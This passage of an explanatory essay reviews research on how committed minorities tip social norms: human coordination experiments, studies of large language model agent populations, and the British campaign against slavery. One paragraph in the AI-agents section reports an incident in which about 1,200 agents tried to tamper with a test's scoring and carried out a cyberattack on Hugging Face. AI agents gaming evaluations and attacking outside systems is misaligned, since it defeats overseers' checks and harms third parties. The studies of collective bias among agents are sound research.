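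*Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021), a commentary on the experiment, opens with a national example of a shared date. On 3 September 1967, the Swedish government made all drivers stop at ten to five in the morning, move to the right-hand side of the road, and drive on at five, so nobody had to be the first to drive on the right. Efferson warns that the example is almost too good, because drivers care only about being on the same side as everyone else, and few norms are so simple.

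Information about what people were doing had a different effect from information about what they wanted. In the baseline, participants learned the totals for each colour one round late. When the researchers removed the delay, to imitate modern communications, only one society in six switched, and people made fewer attempts to start a change. They could see at once that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. This fits the naming-game model, in which an accurate view of current behaviour protects the established name. Publicity can therefore help or hurt a reform that most people want, depending on whether it shows that they want it or that they still follow the old norm.

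Seeing what others do can help a new norm spread once people have begun to switch. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021) tested 20 groups of 12, in which two, three or four members were computer programs. The programs helped to establish one of two options and then kept choosing the other. Everyone could see how many members had chosen each option in the previous round. People tended to repeat their last choice, but they also followed trends. If everyone else had just switched to an option, a person was about 31 percentage points more likely to choose it too. Sixteen groups switched completely, three of them suddenly after many rounds with the old option.

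That success rate is weak evidence about the strength of minorities in general. The group earned its bonus only if all 12 members agreed, and the programs never yielded, so they had a veto and the human players could either join them or forgo the bonus. Reformers rarely have that kind of power over a majority.

### Instigators without followers

Andreoni and colleagues measured participants' attitudes and found that instigators, the people who tried to start a change in the blue and green societies, were more willing to take risks and disliked conformity more than the others. Women and men were equally likely to go first. Most instigators lost money by trying, even in societies that switched, where the large majority would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. Some people are therefore willing to give up earnings for a better norm without being recruited to do so.

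To encourage more instigators, the researchers in one condition promised a reward to the four members who had chosen the winning colour for the longest time. A group of instigators formed in all six societies, but only three switched. The reward motivated people who were already inclined to act, but not the slightly more cautious people who must join next for a cascade to continue. Granovetter's crowd stalls for the same reason when nobody has a threshold of 1.

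Failed attempts also lowered earnings. Members of the three societies that kept to blue despite the reward earned an average of 15.68 points per round, compared with 19.93 in the baseline, where hardly anyone rebelled. Societies of 10 switched half the time, but so slowly and with so many mismatches that their average earnings were the lowest of any condition. Efferson concludes that moving to a better norm can do net harm if the transition takes long enough. This depends partly on the length of the game, since a society that kept the new norm beyond 31 rounds would have more time to recover its losses.

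### When people misjudge one another

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people how fast preferences are changing. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, where most people reject a norm but wrongly think that most others accept it. An unpopular norm is then even more likely to last, because people who would gladly abandon it believe they are alone. Hidden opposition to a government can persist in much the same way.

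In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested what happens when people learn what others really think. They invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, to sessions of about 30. Each man said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home and guessed how many others in the room thought they should. About 87 per cent supported women's right to work, but roughly three-quarters underestimated how many of the others did.

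The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards every man could either take a small gift voucher or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives, and 6 per cent had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent. The informed men's wives were not clearly more likely to have such a job.

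Some men may have told the researchers what they thought sounded respectable, but the sign-ups are harder to dismiss, because each man who signed up gave up a voucher and took a step that could affect his household. These men already held the view, so no minority had to persuade them, and learning one accurate number made some of them readier to act on it. The effect was modest, since about two-thirds of the informed men didn't sign up. The researchers informed individuals rather than following a whole community, so they couldn't observe whether one family's decision prompted the next.

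The Nation (2025) reports a similar misperception about climate change. Surveys in many places find that people underestimate how much others want action. Researchers quoted there predict that correcting the mistake would bring large benefits, perhaps including a social tipping process, but they had not observed this. The remedy also depends on public opinion being better than people suppose. Where most people do support a harmful practice, an honest poll would show reformers that they are outnumbered. *Social norm change*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, notes that some attempts to change behaviour by publicizing norms have backfired.

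### A few students in each school

In *Changing Climates of Conflict* (2016), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow give better evidence for the influence of small groups. They asked the 24,191 students at 56 middle schools in New Jersey whom they chose to spend time with. In a random half of the schools, they then picked a "seed group" of 20 to 32 students at random, roughly 6 per cent of an average school. Project staff met these students regularly and encouraged them to take a public stand against conflict among students. The seed groups designed their own campaigns, which included posters and wristbands.

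Over the school year, disciplinary reports of conflict between students were 30 per cent lower in these schools than in the others. The reduction was larger where the seed group by chance included more "social referents", the students whom the most classmates had named and whose behaviour others were therefore most likely to notice. Friends of the social referents also came to see conflict as less normal.

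Because the researchers chose the participating schools at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any single successful campaign could be. The study also took place in ordinary life over many months. (School staff probably knew whether their school was taking part, which may have influenced what they reported.) But the seed groups were not committed minorities in the strict sense. The researchers picked the students without regard to their convictions, and adults supported them throughout. Their influence depended less on how firmly they held their position than on how many people were watching them. The schools also did not tip, since most of the conflict remained. A group far smaller than any critical mass in the naming experiments can evidently reduce a bad behaviour without ending it.

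### Delay

In all of these experiments, people who changed could expect the benefits fairly soon. In *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015) studied what happens when the benefits come later or may not come at all. Their 195 participants played in groups of five. In some rounds, three members had to choose a new norm for it to replace the old one, and in others one was enough. Both the delay and the higher requirement discouraged change. Letting people talk helped them choose better norms, but not reliably when they were very uncertain whether the change would happen.

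Part of this result is less troubling than it looks. To represent high uncertainty, the researchers cut the new norm's payoff to its expected value if the change had only an even chance of taking effect. Members of a group that switched then earned 70 points each, while members of a group that kept the old norm earned 100. People who kept the old norm in those rounds were not trapped by it, because it paid more. The fairer test offered members 800 points immediately under the old norm or 960 a week later under the new one. Many moral reforms resemble this version because they require sacrifices now for benefits that take years.

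### When a choice becomes a badge

An accurate signal and a good financial reason to change may still achieve little if people associate the new behaviour with an opposing group. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, recruited about 800 Americans around the 2020 presidential election. They formed groups of 12 that were all Democrats or all Republicans, but didn't tell the members this. As in the naming game, members met in random pairs and earned more if both chose the same option from a choice of two.

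Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of its members so that they earned more from the other option whatever their partners did. The other half still earned the most by matching their partners. If the whole group switched, half would be better off than before and nobody would be worse off.

Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #. These groups changed quickly, and the new option spread well beyond the people with a new incentive. The researchers measured this spillover on a scale where 0 means only as many people adopted the new option as had the incentive, and 1 means everyone adopted it. The average was 0.69, which would mean about 85 per cent of people adopting it in a group where half had the incentive.

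In the other groups, the options were pictures showing either Donald Trump or Joe Biden triumphant. The payoffs were the same. Every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden, faster than the groups with neutral symbols had reached agreement. After the incentives changed, the average spillover was slightly negative but not statistically different from zero. Some members switched and others refused, and the groups kept mismatching and losing money until the end. The news that Biden had won made no detectable difference on average.

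The researchers paid half of each group to change, which is twice the share that had been enough to overturn an established name. But these people were not committed to the change, and some gave up the money rather than choose a button with a picture of the other party's candidate. Those who felt most hostile to the other party were the least willing to change. The groups contained no opponents to argue with, since all 12 members supported the same party.

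Efferson, who also worked on the election experiment, thinks there may be no tipping point where two groups define themselves against each other. People's thresholds would then cluster at two extremes, and winning over one group could make the old behaviour more valuable to the other, so more zeal from the reformers would add to the resistance. Ehret and colleagues suggest loosening the tie between a behaviour and a group's identity before promoting the behaviour. Their example is a CNN advertisement from the COVID-19 pandemic, which told viewers that a mask was not a political statement before asking them to wear one. They know of no evidence that it worked.

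## Committed minorities among AI agents

The Democrats and Republicans in the election experiment already had attachments that mattered more to them than money, and the researchers could do little more than observe them. AI agents also have leanings, which come from their training, and researchers can measure these by giving the same agent the same choice thousands of times. An agent in these studies is a copy of a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It receives a description of a situation and returns a decision.

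Populations of agents already interact outside such studies. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were trying to tamper with a test's scoring, and the effort led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

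### Q and M

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 or 2024. Each population consisted of copies of one model. Agents picked letters as names from a list, which the software shuffled every time. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents usually received a record of their last five encounters, but the instructions never mentioned a wider population. With 24 agents and ten letters to choose from, the populations of all four models each settled on a single letter.

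To test the effect of committed minorities, the researchers cut the list to Q and M. They started each population with every agent using one letter, then introduced agents that always gave the other.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67 per cent) | 11 (46 per cent) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5 per cent) | 1 (2 per cent) |
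| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42 per cent) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21 per cent) | 5 (21 per cent) |

The equation for the human game roughly predicts the critical mass for agents with no leaning. If they used the more common letter in a memory of five encounters, it would be about 16.5 per cent, or four agents in 24. Claude's result is close to this. Llama 3's agents remembered only three encounters, for which the equation gives 11 per cent, or between five and six agents in 48. That fits the figure for M but not the one for Q. The other results are far above or below the prediction, and Llama 2's agents gave up M only when the "minority" was two-thirds of the population. Each figure comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3, so a difference of one agent means little.

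The gap between the two letters is much larger than that. When they started with empty memories, populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 populations in 36 and Claude populations in 26. Dislodging M, the favoured letter, generally took a larger minority than dislodging Q. Only Claude, which had the weakest leaning, required a minority of the same size in both directions.

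Llama 3.1 is the extreme case. Populations that began in complete agreement on Q switched to M without a single committed agent, because the agents' own leaning toward M was enough. In the models of human conventions described so far, an established name persists as long as nobody pushes for another.

### A leaning that single agents don't show

With an empty memory, a single agent picked Q and M about equally often. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switched. A preference for M emerged only in the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in its history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, rather than the 85 per cent expected if it treated the letters alike. M therefore came up slightly more often and produced more matches,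 and agents repeated letters that had matched.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction between agents can strengthen, create or reverse a preference. They measured the probability that each of four models would choose each of two words after every possible interaction history, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but two models' populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

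Larger populations were also more predictable. Small populations of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose "African" over "White" in 63 per cent of runs, and large ones did so in every run. For each model and pair of words, there was a size above which every population that reached agreement chose the same word. Chance determined which crowds rioted in Granovetter's city, but it hardly matters in large populations of identical agents, where the agents' leaning determines the result, whether good or bad.

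### Recall or interaction

The agents may only have been repeating their training text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, point out that this text probably included research on games like this one. An agent that works out a convention with its partners and an agent that reproduces the published result would behave the same way. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the matching name, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the program discards an agent's other names after a match, which makes later matches on that name more likely whatever the model does.

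The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), responded in June 2025 with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defend the discarding rule as a standard part of the game. The rule affects one pair at a time, so it doesn't explain how pairs that have agreed on different names later come to share one. They also asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. The models' advice to stick with the first name that works would prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs would stick to different names. An agent following that advice would not yield to a committed minority either, and the advice doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 abandoned Q unprompted.

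The reply is convincing about tipping, because agents reproducing the human result should have had thresholds near 25 per cent, and theirs ranged from zero to 67 per cent. It is less convincing as a general defence, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a problem for this kind of research. Barrie and Törnberg would want to see the same behaviour in a game that no model could have read about, which they admit is hard to devise. The objection is most damaging to research that uses agents as substitutes for people. It matters less for predicting how agents themselves will behave in familiar situations, since a memorised habit can still determine what they do.

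### Twelve smaller models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) compared 12 freely available models with published human results. The naming game again used 24 agents with a memory of five encounters, and committed agents made up 10 to 40 per cent of the population. The convention tipped with a committed minority of 20 per cent in two models, 30 per cent in two and 40 per cent in three. In two others, it survived every minority tested. Another two never formed a convention to overturn, and Bin Tareaf did not run the test on the last model.

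None of the seven measured thresholds fell between 21 and 25 per cent, the range from the human experiments. These thresholds are rough because each is the smallest tested share at which the committed agents won in at least half of the runs. In one run, six committed agents, a quarter of the population, replaced the established name within 162 encounters. But Bin Tareaf chose that run to illustrate the process, so it is little evidence of how often six would win.

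The same study tested whether agreement came from recall. In five models, agents had matched from the very first encounter, which looked like memorised behaviour. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order and had picked the first. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models retested still agreed in every run, but most needed roughly one and a half to two and a half times as many encounters. The agents did adjust to one another, then, although they also shared a leaning towards particular names. (Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order can't explain their results.)

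Small changes to the instructions could matter more than a minority's size. Microsoft's Phi-3 formed conventions in 90 per cent of runs when the instructions described each agent's character in a sentence, but in none when they used a table. It would be unwise to treat any of these thresholds as a fixed property of a model. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger ones may behave differently.

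### Where the committed agents sit

In all these populations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using the recorded behaviour of the four models Flint and colleagues had studied. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five connections, and the best-connected 2.5 per cent had at least 36.

The median critical mass in that network was 3 per cent when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected ones. On a more even network the figures were 6, 13 and 15 per cent. The order was the same in every condition, and it fits the New Jersey school campaigns, which worked better with well-connected students.

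The models' leanings towards particular words mattered as well as the committed agents' positions. When any agent could meet any other, the median minority needed to dislodge a favoured word from a Llama 3.1 population was 24 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for a disfavoured one. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the figures were 44 and 23 per cent. In 15 conditions, all involving Llama, the established word collapsed without any committed agents. In seven others, all of which placed committed agents in the least-connected positions first, the word gave way only when the entire population was committed.

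A convention that withstands one direct challenge is not necessarily secure, as Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) argue in *Indirect tipping*.

### When leanings outweigh numbers

Letters and labels are poor substitutes for opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from social justice to environmental policy, and nine models. At each step, one agent saw which opinion every other agent supported and stated which it supported itself. The chance that it chose the first opinion closely followed

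P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the balance of opinion the agent sees, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to 1 if everyone supports the first. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is the agent's leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero.

If the leaning h is greater than 1, an agent will usually support the first opinion even when everyone else supports the second, so no number of stubborn opponents can win over most of the others. If h is smaller, opponents may win while they are present, but their victory may not last. Once they leave, the population stops changing when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. For β = 2, this equation implies that a converted population stays converted if h is below about 0.27 and returns to its original opinion if h is above that.

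De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents who favoured biological sex classification to a population of 50 that leaned towards gender self-identification. The population switched, and it did not switch back when the stubborn agents left. The researchers also added 225 stubborn agents who favoured fossil fuels to another population of 50, which favoured renewable energy. The stubborn agents outnumbered the rest by more than four to one, but the population returned to renewable energy once they had gone.

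The agents did not always lean this strongly. In more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent for ChatGPT, a population can remain stuck on the opinion it originally leaned against. A temporary minority could therefore do lasting damage or good on many questions where the agents' leaning is weak.

Where the leaning is strong, whoever sets it may matter more than any later group of activists. Reformers in a Llama 3.1 population would need 42 per cent of the agents to replace M with Q, while reformers who preferred M could wait for the population to switch by itself. But developers can influence the leaning through training without controlling it. Probably nobody at Meta wanted M to beat Q, and tests on single agents would not have revealed that it would. A developer who wanted a population of agents to keep to good values would have to test the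 population as well as its members.

These results don't show that a minority can give AI agents new values. When agents switched from Q to M, their short record of recent encounters changed, but the model itself did not. Even the agents that took sides on energy policy only stated an opinion. They had no memory of earlier rounds and never had to act on their answer or give anything up for it.

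## The campaign against British slavery

British campaigners against slavery asked their country to abandon a trade it dominated, whereas AI agents that changed sides gave up nothing and players in the naming game gave up a few cents. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, that British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that both shares were rising. Parliament nevertheless banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an Act to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies.

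Kaufmann and Pape judge that most Britons already thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, although there were no polls to confirm it, so the campaigners did not have to convince them. But hardly anyone acted on this belief before the 1780s. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown compares their inaction to his own habit of walking past homeless people on his way to work. He also eats meat, although he finds it indefensible. He argues that people usually go on doing what they know to be wrong, and that historians need to explain the rare occasions when they organise to stop it.

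### Quakers against slaveholding Quakers

The Quakers, a Protestant group, were the first community to question slavery consistently. Some were objecting by the 1680s, when other Quakers owned or traded slaves. The objectors argued that slavery depended on violence, which Quakers rejected, and encouraged wealth and pride in people who were supposed to live simply. Brown thinks it mattered that Quakers had no priesthood. Anyone could speak as a matter of conscience, so the majority could not silence objectors by declaring them unorthodox.

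Benjamin Lay was among the most abrasive of them. He had seen slavery in Barbados, and he staged dramatic protests to shame Quakers who owned slaves. Many of his contemporaries mocked him. The philosopher William MacAskill made British abolition a central example in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Wyman-McCarthy notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill keeps a picture of Lay on his desk.

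During the 1760s and 1770s, Quakers decided that anyone who continued to own slaves could no longer be a member. This is the part of the history that most resembles the simulations, because a few people who would not give way eventually converted their whole community. It took them about eighty years, and they were helped by circumstances. Many Quakers feared that they had become less devout than their grandparents, and giving up slaves was a way to recover their identity. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, slaves usually made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population and did the same work as poor white people, so the economy did not depend on them. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but its economy did depend on slavery, and the objectors there failed to start a reform movement.

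A rule for Quakers did not oblige anyone else to give up slavery. When American Quakers asked wealthy Quakers in London to press Parliament to end the slave trade, the Londoners were reluctant to cause controversy. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, did more than anyone to spread the argument beyond the Quakers, through pamphlets he sent across the colonies and to England.

Benezet found an audience because of the American Revolution. Colonists were claiming natural rights against Parliament, and Benezet asked why slaves did not have them too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown stresses that neither side was proposing to free anyone. But each had an interest in treating slavery as somebody's fault rather than as the way the world worked. If owning slaves was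 shameful, opposing slavery became a sign of virtue. Brown named his 2006 book *Moral Capital* after the credit that people could earn by opposing slavery and use for other purposes.

### The committee and its petitions

Quakers petitioned Parliament in 1783, and in 1787 a committee in London began to coordinate a national campaign against the slave trade. Nine of its twelve founders were Quakers and three were Anglicans, including Granville Sharp and Thomas Clarkson. Brown considers Clarkson the most important individual in the movement, because he was the first to imagine a national public campaign and spent the next twenty years on it. William Wilberforce, another Anglican, led the campaign in Parliament.

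Kaufmann and Pape attribute nearly all the campaign's money and organisation to Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists). The Dissenters kept in the background because conservatives found Anglican leaders less threatening. The growth of Methodism and other evangelical movements gave the campaign a base it had not created.

Many of these believers pitied the slaves and also feared for Britain. They expected God to punish nations for their sins, and some thought he had already begun by taking away the American colonies. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system that oppressed Dissenters at home. Kaufmann and Pape argue that these beliefs explain why so many people accepted the cost of helping strangers thousands of miles away. The same people had little respect for African cultures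 and hoped to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers. Their victory spread those values along with their opposition to slavery.

In 1788, local committees sent Parliament 102 petitions with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures. Kaufmann and Pape put the 1791–92 total at slightly less than 20 per cent of Britain's adult men, which would make the 1788 total about 3 per cent. According to the Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Campaigning against Slavery*, an early petition from Manchester had 10,639 names, more than a fifth of the town's population. Women could not sign, and adult men are usually about a quarter of a population, so most of the town's men must have signed if the count is accurate.

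Organisation had a visible effect. Clarkson travelled more than 35,000 miles around Britain collecting evidence and encouraging local groups. In 1792 William Dickson toured Scotland for three months on behalf of the London committee, and Scotland sent 185 of that year's 519 petitions. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* gives Dickson most of the credit for the Scottish petitions.

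These petitions don't show that a fifth of British men were committed in the sense used in the simulations. Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people whether they are for slavery or against it. Signing was easy, because it made people look virtuous and most had no stake in the trade. Some supporters were willing to make sacrifices. A 1789 petition signed by 769 Sheffield cutlers acknowledged that they would probably lose exports to Africa. At least 300,000 people boycotted sugar grown by slaves in the early 1790s, according to *The abolitionist campaigns*, a page for schoolchildren, and sales of Indian sugar rose more than tenfold. The committed core was probably smaller still. In 1807 the three largest Dissenting groups together made up about 3.5 per cent of adults, and not all of their members were activists.

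### Fifteen years of defeats

In 1791 the House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. It voted for abolition the following year, but the House of Lords shelved the measure. Further bills failed in 1795, 1796, 1798, 1799, 1804 and 1805. Royal Museums Greenwich reports that British ships made around 1,340 slaving voyages between 1791 and 1800 and carried nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas.

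Both sides had a committed minority in Parliament. Wilberforce could usually count on about thirty MPs, whom their opponents mockingly called the Saints. Estimates of the core group defending the planters and slave traders range from about twenty to thirty-six. In the simulations with committed people on both sides, two small groups of equal size produced a deadlock, and Parliament was also deadlocked for years. Most MPs, however, weighed abolition against party loyalty, property rights and the needs of the empire, rather than copying the opinion they heard most often.

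The war with revolutionary France, which began in 1793, made abolition harder to win. Conservatives came to fear that any reform would lead to revolution. Few abolitionists wanted a republic, but republicans supported abolition, and the French revolutionaries abolished slavery in their own colonies. Sheffield sent a petition with 8,000 names in 1793, when working people in the manufacturing towns were starting to organise politically, and Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* suggests that such popular support could scare the government.

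The situation reversed after Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, because British politicians could then present abolition as evidence of their country's superiority to France. The naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 made the empire more secure. The prime minister, William Pitt, who had voted for abolition but never made it government policy, died in January 1806. The coalition that followed included several long-standing abolitionists who had come to power for reasons unrelated to slavery. Brown describes abolition as one of the few things they could achieve together. In May 1806 Parliament banned the slave trade to colonies captured from France, and in February 1807 it passed a complete ban. The government fell a few weeks later in a dispute over the rights of Catholics.

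The abolitionists had caused none of this, but they had kept the question before Parliament for nearly twenty years, so a sympathetic government could act quickly during its short time in office.

Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting alliance a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two groups of politicians vote for each other's favourite measures. The Saints would not compromise on slavery and disagreed among themselves about most other things, so they had no votes to offer in return. Their allies gained only credit for supporting a popular moral cause. Abolition was also safer for the ruling class than other popular reforms, because its main effects would be overseas and it would not change the distribution of power in Britain.

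### From the trade to slavery itself

Abolitionists had expected that ending the slave trade would eventually end slavery too, but planters treated their slaves no better than before. In 1823 the movement began a second campaign, to free everyone enslaved under British rule. The government defeated an emancipation bill that year and offered further regulation instead, which abolitionists regarded as a delaying tactic. By 1831 the national Anti-Slavery Society had links with 1,300 local societies.

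The political opening again came from outside the campaign. An economic depression, poor harvests and widespread unrest strengthened demands for parliamentary reform, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class men the vote. Dissenters were about 6 per cent of adults by the mid-1830s, but after the Act they made up an estimated 21 per cent of the electorate. Abolitionists published a list of candidates who had pledged to support emancipation, and voters elected between 140 and 200 of them. The planters' core group in the Commons, which had grown to between 35 and 56 members in the mid-1820s, fell to between 12 and 19.

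Even so, the new Parliament was slow to act. In May 1833 abolitionists presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. Parliament then passed the Emancipation Act, but on terms that suited owners. Former slaves had to serve five to seven years of forced labour, called an "apprenticeship". Owners received £20 million in compensation, while the people they had enslaved received no money. Officials expected the compensation to require a 4 per cent increase in taxes for ten years.

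Most abolitionists opposed compensating slave owners, because they denied that anyone could legitimately own a person. Parliament passed the law they wanted against slavery but did not accept this argument. It was full of property owners, and Brown says that such men worried about the precedent of taking property away, even when they found slavery abhorrent.

Apprenticeship soon failed. Owners treated apprentices much as they had treated slaves, and apprentices resisted working under coercion. Abolitionists began another campaign in 1837. The following March, 215 of the 484 MPs who voted supported ending apprenticeship immediately, although the leaders of both parties opposed this. After more petitions and meetings, the government gave in and apprenticeship ended in August 1838, fifty-one years after the London committee first met.

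### Resistance in the colonies

The abolitionists were a minority in Britain, but the slaves they were trying to help had no vote and far outnumbered free people in most of the British West Indies. Brown has little doubt that nearly all of these slaves would have called their treatment a violation of their rights. Slaves ran away, founded independent communities in remote areas and sometimes rebelled, despite punishments that included mutilation.

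People who objected to their own enslavement did not always object to slavery itself. Brown describes West African princes, some of them slave traders, whom other traders seized and shipped to the Americas. After returning home, they went back to trading slaves. He argues that before the middle of the eighteenth century, most people who resisted slavery hoped to free themselves and those close to them, because they had no realistic way to overthrow the whole system.

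The main exception began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Enslaved people overthrew what was probably the richest slave colony in the Americas and ended slavery there without waiting for a European parliament to act. No earlier revolt in the Americas had ended slavery so completely. The revolution's effect on the British campaign is harder to judge. It showed that enslaved people could defeat their owners, which made the colonies look less secure. But it also helped British planters by removing a major competitor from the sugar market, and it added to conservative fears of revolution.

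The rising in Jamaica in 1831–32 had a clearer effect. Its best-known leader was Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher. Planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The news reached Britain just before many Methodists and Baptists gained the vote. Thomas Buxton, Wilberforce's successor as the movement's leader in Parliament, warned the Commons in 1832 that the colonies faced civil war unless Parliament abolished slavery. The rebels had made keeping slavery look dangerous, and the planters' revenge had turned the most committed voters in Britain against the planters.

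Rebellion did not have this effect everywhere. In Cuba, then a Spanish colony, a revolt in 1844 led to harsh repression of free black people and a law against searching plantations for illegally imported slaves. Cuban rebels had no large bloc of sympathetic voters in Spain. The evidence from Jamaica and Cuba fits the idea that revolt and campaigning strengthened each other, and it is hard to measure how much each contributed.

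### Abolition at gunpoint

When Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, British abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Several governments agreed in principle to end the trade, but traders evaded British patrols by sailing under whichever country's flag still protected them. Ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. After 1835 the British government increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships to about thirty, began searching Portuguese and Brazilian ships without permission and, in 1850, sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. Brazil enforced its ban that year, and Cuba did so in 1867.

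Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They consider it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. For comparison, wealthy countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

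In this estimate, naval, legal and diplomatic costs account for only 0.05 per cent of national income and compensation to owners for another 0.09 per cent. Nearly all the rest is higher sugar prices and lost business, such as profits from the slave trade and exports to the West Indies. (The items in Kaufmann and Pape's table add up to 1.95 per cent, but their total seems to leave out the 0.17 per cent for reduced exports to West Africa.) The figures for lost business and sugar prices depend on assumptions about how much Britain would have earned if it had kept trading slaves, but some losses were certainly real. Sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the thirty-five years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

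The patrols alone achieved less than their cost might suggest. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. That is about one for every fourteen people shipped between 1811 and 1850. The larger effect came when Brazil, the biggest remaining market, closed. In 1846 Britain had undermined its own policy when it ended the higher duties on foreign sugar and so raised demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

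Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, treats international treaties, enforced by courts, as essential to ending the slave trade, while Kaufmann and Pape emphasise how easily traders escaped the treaties. They credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade. If that estimate is right, the new norm spread among states mainly because Britain bribed and coerced the others, and much less because governments followed one another's example. Brown points out that European powers, including Britain, later justified colonising Africa partly as a campaign to stamp out slavery there.

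British governments persisted because abandoning the policy was politically dangerous. In elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties' shares of the national vote differed by 4 to 16 percentage points. Each voter who switches parties narrows the gap by two votes, so closing these gaps would have taken 2 to 8 per cent of voters. If Dissenters were 21 per cent of voters, one in ten of them could have closed the smallest gap by switching, and fewer than two in five could have closed the largest. This is only a rough guide, because seats did not follow the national vote exactly. In 1841, thirty-three of the government's own MPs deserted it after it proposed to let in more slave-grown sugar, and it fell.

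A committed minority in a closely divided democracy can therefore prevail without converting most people if its members will switch parties over a single issue and both parties want their votes. In the naming game, by contrast, the minority won only by changing what everyone else did.

### Was slavery going to end anyway?

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic account in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to The New York Review of Books, he argued that profits from plantations and the slave trade supplied much of the capital for Britain's Industrial Revolution. He also argued that the plantations went into irreversible decline after American independence, as British opinion turned towards free trade. On this account, Britain abandoned slavery once it was no longer useful, and moral arguments mattered much less than the abolitionists believed.

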